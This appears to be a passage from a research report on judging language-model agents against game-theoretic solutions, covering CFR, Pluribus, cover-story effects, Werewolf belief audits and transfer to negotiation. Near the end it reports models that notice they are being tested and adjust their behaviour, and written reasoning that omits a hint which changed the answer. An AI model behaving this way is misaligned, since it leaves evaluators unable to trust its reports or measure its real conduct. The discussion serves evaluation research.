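| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. If one player learns to play A and the other learns to play B, each follows an equilibrium policy, but both get nothing. An evaluator whose solver found the equilibrium at B would therefore give an agent that plays A a value loss of 1, although A is an equally good convention. In Kuhn poker, by contrast, an agent that follows a different equilibrium from the reference has a value loss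 of zero.

A third player can cause problems even in a zero-sum game. In another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, player 0 either relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. A successful attack takes one point from its target. Defending keeps player 0 safe, and if players 1 and 2 attack each other, their attacks cancel out.

Suppose player 0 relaxes and the other two attack each other. This is an equilibrium in which everyone gets zero. If player 1 alone switches to attacking player 0, it gains a point there but loses one to player 2. If both switch, they each gain a point and player 0 loses two. Equilibrium rules out a profitable change by any one player, but not by two players at once. Player 0 could have guaranteed itself a payoff of zero by defending.

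### What CFR guarantees in these games

CFR can run on games with more than two players or partly shared interests, and each player's average regret still approaches zero. In these games, however, that doesn't guarantee that the average policies approximate a Nash equilibrium. It guarantees only that the history of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on each other.

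Averaging each player's policy separately removes that dependence. In the coordination game, suppose both players choose A on odd iterations and B on even ones. They earn 1 every time and have no regret. But each player's average policy is to choose A half the time, and two players who do this independently match only half the time, so they earn 0.5 on average.

*Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) proves that the average policy can even be strictly dominated, meaning that some other policy does better whatever the opponent does. For example, if the row player had a third option that always pays 0.75, the alternating play would still leave no regret, because it earns 1. But the row player's average policy would earn only 0.5 against any opponent, so the third option would strictly dominate it.

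Gibson also shows that, under certain conditions, CFR stops using strictly dominated actions, and then any actions that become dominated once those are gone. In ordinary Kuhn poker, it first rules out calling a bet with the jack or folding to one with the king, and then opening with a bet on the queen. An evaluator can mark a strictly dominated action as a mistake in any game, because that label doesn't depend on an equilibrium, but few decisions in a large game can be judged this way.

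Gibson proves a stronger result for two players whose payoffs nearly cancel. If the payoffs always sum to within δ of zero and average regret approaches zero, then in the limit neither player can gain more than 2δ by deviating from their average policy. For example, if a poker room takes at most 0.05 chips from each hand, CFR gets within 0.1 chips of an equilibrium.

CFR often does well in practice without a guarantee. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) cites a CFR solution to four-card, three-player Kuhn poker in which no player could gain more than 0.0045 by changing policy. But Ganzfried (2026) found in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* that with a fifth card, CFR improved for several hundred iterations and then got significantly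 worse. Ganzfried knows of no exact algorithm that can solve the five-card version.

An evaluator can still measure how much each player would gain by changing policy alone, but a low figure doesn't show that the policies are safe to combine with others. MacQueen and Wright tested this in three-player Leduc poker by running CFR+ from different random starting points and mixing policies from separate runs, and found that the players lost little. They explain this by showing that, near these policies, the game behaves much like a set of separate two-player zero-sum games. A toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends on shared conventions, did not have this property.

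### Pluribus and six-player poker

*Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. Pluribus computed a blueprint strategy through self-play with a form of CFR, then refined it by search during play. It did not adapt to its opponents' habits. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won 4.8 bb/100 after the AIVAT correction, with a standard error of 2.5. In another 10,000 hands, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time and won 3.2 bb/100 on average, with a standard error of 1.5.

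Pluribus is good evidence that self-play can produce excellent poker without a theoretical guarantee. Its match results don't show that it plays close to an equilibrium, or that any particular action was correct. Brown and Sandholm doubt that equilibrium is the right goal with six players, and aimed instead to beat strong humans consistently. If a language model chooses a different action from Pluribus in one hand, the choice may be wrong, or there may be a good reason to expect different behaviour from the other five players.

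PokerBench's labels for the opening round have a similar weakness, because they come from a six-player game. Fixing the policies of all the other players can give firmer labels. The agent then faces an ordinary decision problem with a well-defined best response, although the labels are correct only for those opponents.

### Whether to keep the equilibrium as the default

In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium requires no model of the opponent. Its guarantee holds even if the opponent changes its play or sets a trap, and every agent faces the same standard. It is the natural choice when the prompt describes a strong opponent, or when the agent has seen too few hands to learn anything about a weak one.

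Keeping to the equilibrium is a poor choice when the opponent is weak and the agent has had time to notice. In Li and Huang's Leduc matches, an agent that did so would have fallen short of the best response by more than a chip per hand. A score based on distance from the equilibrium would reward that agent for ignoring its evidence, and an evaluator might conclude that it reasons better than an agent that correctly worked out how its opponent plays.

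A sensible compromise is to keep the equilibrium as the default and require the agent to give reasons for departing from it. If the agent says its opponent never bluffs, the evaluator can check the claim against the hands the agent has seen, check that folding follows from it, and compute how exploitable the new policy is. The evaluator should also state in the prompt whether the opponent may adapt, because folding every queen is excellent play against an opponent who never bluffs but risky if the opponent could start bluffing.

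## Applying the results where no solver exists

Suppose an agent contradicts its own numbers in a fifth of its poker decisions, and a company is considering letting it negotiate supply contracts. The company might conclude that the methods used to test the agent in poker will also work for negotiations, that the agent will make the same kind of mistake there, or that it will make that mistake about a fifth of the time. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

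### Methods, failure types and rates

Of the eight properties that Kingston and colleagues score, five depend on the equilibrium, and the other three need no solver because they compare the agent with itself. One of those three properties is whether an agent plays the same way after relabelling that leaves the payoffs unchanged, and the models they tested often didn't. In games other than Dark Hex, relabelling moved the action probabilities by a total variation distance of up to 0.21 for Qwen, 0.38 for OLMo and 0.19 for Mistral.

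The company could run this test on a negotiation by swapping the names of the two firms. It could also ask for an explicit decision line, report a chance level beside every agreement score, and repeat the test at a second temperature. But it couldn't measure value loss, exploitability or the distance from an equilibrium posterior, because calculating them requires a solution to the game.

The argument for expecting the same types of failure in negotiation as in poker is that the same models, with similar prompts, do both. Yufeng Wang therefore calls a failure measured in poker a "candidate mechanism" for problems in richer settings. One prediction is that an agent told to be tough will describe itself as tough but act cautiously, much as the poker agents talked themselves out of raises that their own rule required. Wang also cites a 2025 marketplace experiment by Anthropic, in which Claude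 agents negotiated for people and instructions to be more aggressive barely changed the outcomes. That result fits the prediction, but it could also occur if the other side refused to concede.

Failures that appear in unrelated tasks are better evidence. In both Foster's matrix games and Yang and Zhang's problem about RNA, language models worked out the right mixture of actions and then nearly always picked the same action. A company that needs its language-model negotiator to be unpredictable has good reason to expect the same failure.

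Rates are much less likely to carry over, since they vary widely even between small games. Qwen's actions agreed with its stated beliefs 13 percentage points more often than chance in Kuhn poker and 30 points more often in Liar's Dice. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) grades the complexity of simple two-player games by how much reasoning they require, how ambiguous their equilibria are and how far the players' interests conflict. Models chose the action that followed from the game's structure less often in more complex games. The correlation was about −0.4 for the standard models and for people playing the same games, but only −0.18 for GPT-OSS, a reasoning model that was already close to a perfect score.

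*Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) tests a related kind of transfer by training models on one solved game and measuring whether they get better or worse at another. The choice of the two games explained 77.1% of the variation in the results, while the choice of model explained 2.8%. Two features of a game predicted transfer to games left out of the analysis: how random its equilibrium play is, and how much the best action depends on the opponent. Descriptions of the payoffs alone did not predict it. This suggests asking whether a negotiation requires the same behaviour as poker, such as bluffing at a certain rate, and not just whether its payoffs look similar. But all the games in the study were small payoff tables, so it doesn't show how far the pattern extends.

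### The same payoffs under a different cover story

The smallest step away from a solved game is to change its story. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) calls a framing payoff-equivalent if every action in the new story corresponds to one in the original game and every combination of actions gives both players the same payoffs as in the original.

For instance, Kuhn poker could be rewritten as a legal dispute. Two firms each put up $1 million, and each privately learns whether its evidence is weak, medium or strong, with no two alike. Either firm may demand another $1 million from both sides, and the other must match it or concede. If neither concedes, the firm with the stronger evidence wins. The solver's numbers still apply, so after the first firm passes, a second firm with weak evidence should raise the stakes one time in three. An agent that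 bluffs at this rate with cards but never in the dispute is responding to the wording. It may have a decent reason, such as not wanting to mislead people in a legal matter, so the evaluator should read what it wrote before calling this an error.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 experiment by Lorè and Heydari, in which three models played four games under different stories that left the payoffs unchanged. One story was a business meeting between chief executives and another was a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. The table shows how often each model cooperated, with the business figure first. The rates are approximate because the researchers read them from published charts.

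| Game | Best choice for a player who wants only its own points | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect, whatever the other does | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Snowdrift (Chicken) | Do the opposite of the other | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag Hunt | Do the same as the other | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | Cooperate, whatever the other does | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

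The friendly story raised cooperation by an average of 44 percentage points across the twelve pairings of model and game. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report 31 points because they shrink every effect by 30% as a precaution.

In Stag Hunt, the change could reflect good reasoning, since a friend is more likely to cooperate, which makes cooperation the best reply. That explanation fails in Snowdrift, where a selfish player who expects cooperation should defect. The story seems to have changed what GPT-4 was trying to achieve, and an evaluator who scored it against the selfish equilibrium would get opposite results from the two stories. GPT-3.5 was the most stable of the three, but stability alone does not show competence, since GPT-3.5 chose the worse action most of the time in Prisoner's Delight.

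These models are long outdated. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer ones on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each scenario has the structure of a simple two-player game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, the models cooperated 47% of the time on average, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected 91% of the time, which is the equilibrium action.

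Adding numerical payoffs to the stories had a smaller effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken scenarios, it raised equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of choices that were best for both players together by 10.6 points. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly changed their play.

The stories aren't strictly payoff-equivalent to the bare tables. The weapons scenario mentions accidental escalation and drones that kill without human confirmation, so a model might limit its weapons to protect people whose payoffs aren't in the table. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to what the models would do in a real arms negotiation, even if someone had written down the correct payoffs for both states.

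*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) uses a bluffing game that is closer to poker. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. Catching a bluff gains four points and a false accusation loses two, so a challenge breaks even when one claim in three is a bluff. In the paper's computed equilibrium, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and the rest tell the truth, so the bluffing rate among players holding 3 or less is two thirds.

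They gave two models three descriptions of the game, and recorded how often players with 3 or less bluffed:

| Model | Narrative description | Formal description | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |

An evaluator who tested GPT-4o-mini only on the narrative version would conclude that it hardly ever bluffs, even though its bluffing rate on the formal version matched the equilibrium almost exactly. Haiku's rate was the same across versions, so the effect of a cover story seems to depend heavily on the model.

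Each condition had only ten games, and the descriptions differed in more than their story. Only the narrative used the word "bluff", with an example, while the other two displayed the range of legal claims each round. Pechon-Elkins and Chun say they can't separate the effects of these differences. They also had to correct the experiment because a logging error in the first release had made bluffing appear to vanish under both plainer descriptions.

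Sobotka and colleagues found that their results about beliefs held up when they presented the repeated games as financial decisions and The Chameleon as a hunt for a corporate spy, although they did not disguise their poker game. A model's ability to infer may therefore depend less on the story than its choices do.

### Adding conversation to a solved game

Negotiation also involves talk. In a two-player zero-sum game, talking doesn't change the solution as long as messages don't affect payoffs and aren't binding, because each player can ignore them and follow the equilibrium policy. An evaluator could therefore let agents chat during Kuhn poker and still judge their play against the same solution.

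The conversation would add something new to measure, because an agent's messages might reveal its cards. Suppose player 2 bets at exactly the equilibrium frequencies, but its messages after betting reveal whether it is bluffing. When player 1 holds the queen, it can then call if player 2 has the jack and fold if player 2 has the king. This raises player 1's average result with the queen from −1/3 to +1/6 of a chip. Since player 1 holds the queen in a third of hands, the agent's policy now has an exploitability of 1/6 of a chip per hand.

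When the players' interests partly coincide, talk can change which outcomes are stable. Cobben and colleagues tested this by telling models about messages exchanged before the choice. This helped overall but made things worse in Chicken, where the share of scenarios in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 26%. A model that learns the other side will swerve does best by going straight, and two models that both reason this way crash. The models read the exchange in the prompt instead of talking to each other, so the result shows how they react to a described agreement, not how well they negotiate one.

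Pechon-Elkins and Chun had models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with promises in plain language. The models cooperated in about 89% to 95% of valid moves through all 15 rounds. The paper's first release used defecting every time as its benchmark, which is the standard solution when the last round is known. But the prompt never told the models when the game would end, and cooperation can be an equilibrium when the end is unknown. The high cooperation rate is therefore consistent with a solution of the game the models were given.

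### Open tasks with one computable part

Suppose an agent must read several reports about a painting, estimate what it is worth to a client and bid for it at auction. Under some auction rules, the evaluator can compute the right bid for a given estimate, even though nobody can compute the right reading of the reports.

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a private value equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the rival bids half its value. A bid *b* of up to $50 then wins with probability 2*b*/100, so a bidder with value *v* earns (*v* − *b*) × 2*b*/100 on average, which is highest at *b* = *v*/2. A bidder with a value of $80 earns $32 on average by bidding $40 and $20 by bidding $60, so the higher bid has a value loss of $12.

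The evaluator can apply this calculation to the agent's own estimate to check whether the bid is consistent with it, without judging the estimate itself. If the agent values the painting at $80 and bids $60, it has either misjudged the competition or ignored its own figures, and its written reasoning may show which.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun included an auction of this kind, but its results cannot be used as evidence of bidding skill. A limit on response length caused some models to return empty answers, and the program silently replaced each one with the equilibrium bid. It replaced 89% of Kimi K2's auction responses this way, so the model looked like an excellent bidder even though it had mostly failed to answer. The researchers withdrew the conclusions they had drawn from the auction.

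Parts of bargaining can be computed too. If a supplier's final offer is $90 a unit and the company has a firm alternative at $85 for identical goods, accepting the offer loses $5 a unit. Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game tests this comparison in its simplest form, and only one of twelve models set its threshold correctly. Earlier rounds are harder to score, because a good opening demand depends on what the other side will accept. A perfect score on the final decision is therefore only weak evidence that an agent negotiated well in the rounds before it.

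### The Werewolf audit

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) uses no solver at all. It studies Werewolf games with nine players. Three are werewolves, who know each other and choose someone to kill each night. Each day, the living players talk and then vote to remove a suspect. The other six players include a seer, who can check one player's identity each night, and a witch, who can save or poison someone. All 1,080 games used the same DeepSeek model.

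In place of an equilibrium posterior, the researchers built a program that keeps probabilities for every player's role. After an event such as an accusation, it changes the log-odds of a role by

Δ = *w* × *d* × *c*

where *w* is the weight of that kind of event, *d* is the direction in which it points, and *c* is the credibility of the speaker. For illustration, suppose a player is 30% likely to be a werewolf. An accusation with a total effect of +0.8 raises this to 49%, while one from a speaker with half the credibility raises it to 39%.

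The Werewolf update resembles Bayes' rule in form, but the researchers chose its weights by hand and do not claim that the resulting probabilities are correct. In Kuhn poker, by contrast, the equilibrium betting frequencies determine how far a bet should change a belief.

The agents' actions matched the program's top suspect only about 21% of the time when both sides could see its probabilities. Gao and colleagues call this a lower bound on how much the agents used the information, since an agent might use it to narrow the list of suspects or to speak more cautiously. A random choice among eight living opponents would match 12.5% of the time, and more often as players die, so the agents may not have been far above chance.

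The average also mixes players with opposite aims. Agreement was 37% when only the good side received the probabilities and 9% when only the werewolves did. A werewolf's top suspect is often a teammate, whom it usually has good reason to protect. Much of the disagreement could therefore be sensible play.

Kingston and colleagues warn against comparing this 21% with their own agreement scores. They counted any best response to an agent's own stated belief as agreement, while Gao and colleagues counted only an exact match with a program's top suspect. If three players are 60%, 59% and 58% likely to be werewolves, voting for the third counts as a mismatch even though it is almost as good as voting for the first.

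Without a solver, the evaluator can't tell how much a mismatch reduces the agent's expected payoff or whether the program's belief was better than the agent's. The true roles become known after each game, so the evaluator can check the program's average accuracy. Its top suspect was a werewolf 69% of the time, but this figure includes the werewolves' knowledge of their teammates. When only the good side had access to the program, the figure was 49%, compared with roughly 38% for a random guess. Even if a suspect turns out to be innocent, the vote may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

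The good side nevertheless won more often when agents saw the probabilities, taking 39% of 200 games instead of 20.5% with the same random seeds. Oddly, it won 31% of games when only the werewolves saw them, but 25% when only the good side did. Gao and colleagues say they haven't found the cause. They suggest testing a prompt with shuffled probabilities, which would show whether the information matters or merely having a section about beliefs.

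When agents were told more forcefully to follow the top suspect, agreement rose only from 25% to 28%, and the good side's win rate fell from 41% to 36%. With 80 games in each condition, that drop could be chance. The result still shows why agreement is a risky target when nobody has established that the recommended action is right.

### Faithfulness outside games

Research on whether models' written reasoning is faithful mostly uses questions with known answers. In one common test, researchers add a hint to an exam question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out part of why the model gave that answer.

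*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several such studies. One found that QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but it used only hints of this flattering kind. Another found that written reasoning was also often unfaithful on ordinary prompts without planted hints. According to the review, faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning together. A faithfulness rate measured in poker is therefore unlikely to hold for contract negotiations.

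A solver could not have produced these findings, because its output doesn't show what caused an answer. The researchers had to change the prompt and see whether the answer changed. A solver can provide the correct belief and show how much an agent loses by acting on a wrong one, which a hint experiment alone doesn't do.

The two approaches would work well together. Suppose an agent playing as player 2 in Kuhn poker holds the queen, faces a bet, and sees a note saying that most experts call here. If its calling rate rises from a third to 100% while its text discusses only pot odds, the text omits the reason for the change. Value loss would stay at zero, but the policy's exploitability would rise from zero to 1/9 of a chip, so the harm from the unmentioned hint could be measured.

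### Fixed rules, familiar games and recognisable tests

A solved game has fixed rules and known payoffs, so an evaluator can call an action a mistake and not merely a difference in priorities. Real tasks seldom have both, which limits what the results cover. For example, a negotiator has to work out what its client wants and which offers are possible, and a card game tests neither skill. The equilibrium can even be the wrong goal, as in the weapons scenario, where both states end up in an arms race by following it.

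Poker is also common in training data, so disguised rules, altered payoffs and newly generated games help separate reasoning from memorised solutions. Nie and colleagues used fresh payoff tables at every training step, and the trained models' answers changed little when the researchers reordered the actions or rescaled the payoffs, which is good evidence that the models had learned a procedure. But when the payoffs changed from whole numbers to draws from a bell curve, the benefit of the training method varied with the random seed and the format. So even a model that hasn't memorised the solutions may not perform as well when the setting changes modestly.

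Familiarity with poker can also make an agent look worse than it is. A model may have learned bad poker advice that has no counterpart in procurement, so a failure in poker could overstate the risk in other settings.

Agents may recognise a test and behave differently. *Framing the Game* (2025) points out that showing a payoff table tells the model it is playing a game. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) describes a coordination game to 14 models and asks whether it reminds them of any known theory and how they expect play to develop. An evaluator could ask an agent the same questions about a disguised version of Kuhn poker, in a separate conversation so that asking doesn't affect play.

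Cobben and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning of ten of their models for signs that those models had noticed a test and adjusted to it. It found such signs in 0.34% of samples on average, and in no more than 2% for any model. This is reassuring about obvious cases, but the checking model could detect only what the models wrote down. If written reasoning sometimes omits a hint that changed the answer, it could also omit that the model had noticed a test.

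### What would establish transfer

Researchers could test whether a method works in games without a solver by trying its solver-free version in a game that has one. For example, they could hand-specify a belief program for Liar's Dice, like the one for Werewolf, and compare its probabilities with the equilibrium posterior. If the program flags the same bad decisions as the solver, its judgments in unsolved games become more credible. The same check would work for a model that judges written reasoning.

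The best evidence that a type of failure carries over from a solved game to a setting without a solver would be a remedy that works in both. Suppose an agent contradicts its own equity estimate in poker and its own cost estimate in a negotiation. If a program that applies the agent's stated rule to its stated numbers removes the poker errors, it should also remove the negotiation errors. If it doesn't, the two failures are probably only superficially similar.

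A claim about rates should be tested against a prediction made in advance. If the contradiction rate is 20% in poker, the researchers might predict a rate of 15% to 25% in a disguised version of the game, then in a version with conversation, and finally in negotiations with a computable last step. About 250 independent decisions in each setting would be enough to measure a rate near 20% to within 5 percentage points. The prediction should also be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as assuming that every model fails at the new task's average rate.

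They would need to vary the prompts as well. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares neutral, moralised and risk-focused descriptions of one Prisoner's Dilemma, and presents earlier rounds as either a table or a narrative. If the rate differs as much between two descriptions of poker as between poker and negotiation, there is no single poker rate to transfer.

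To test whether models that do badly in one setting also do badly in another, a study needs enough models to detect a correlation. Pechon-Elkins and Chun first reported a correlation of −0.95 between empathic and adversarial skill, which they interpreted as a trade-off. Once they removed invalid responses, only four models remained and the correlation was −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to +0.85. With four models, even a perfect match between two rankings has a p-value of 0.083 in an exact two-sided test, so no result could have reached the usual 5% threshold.
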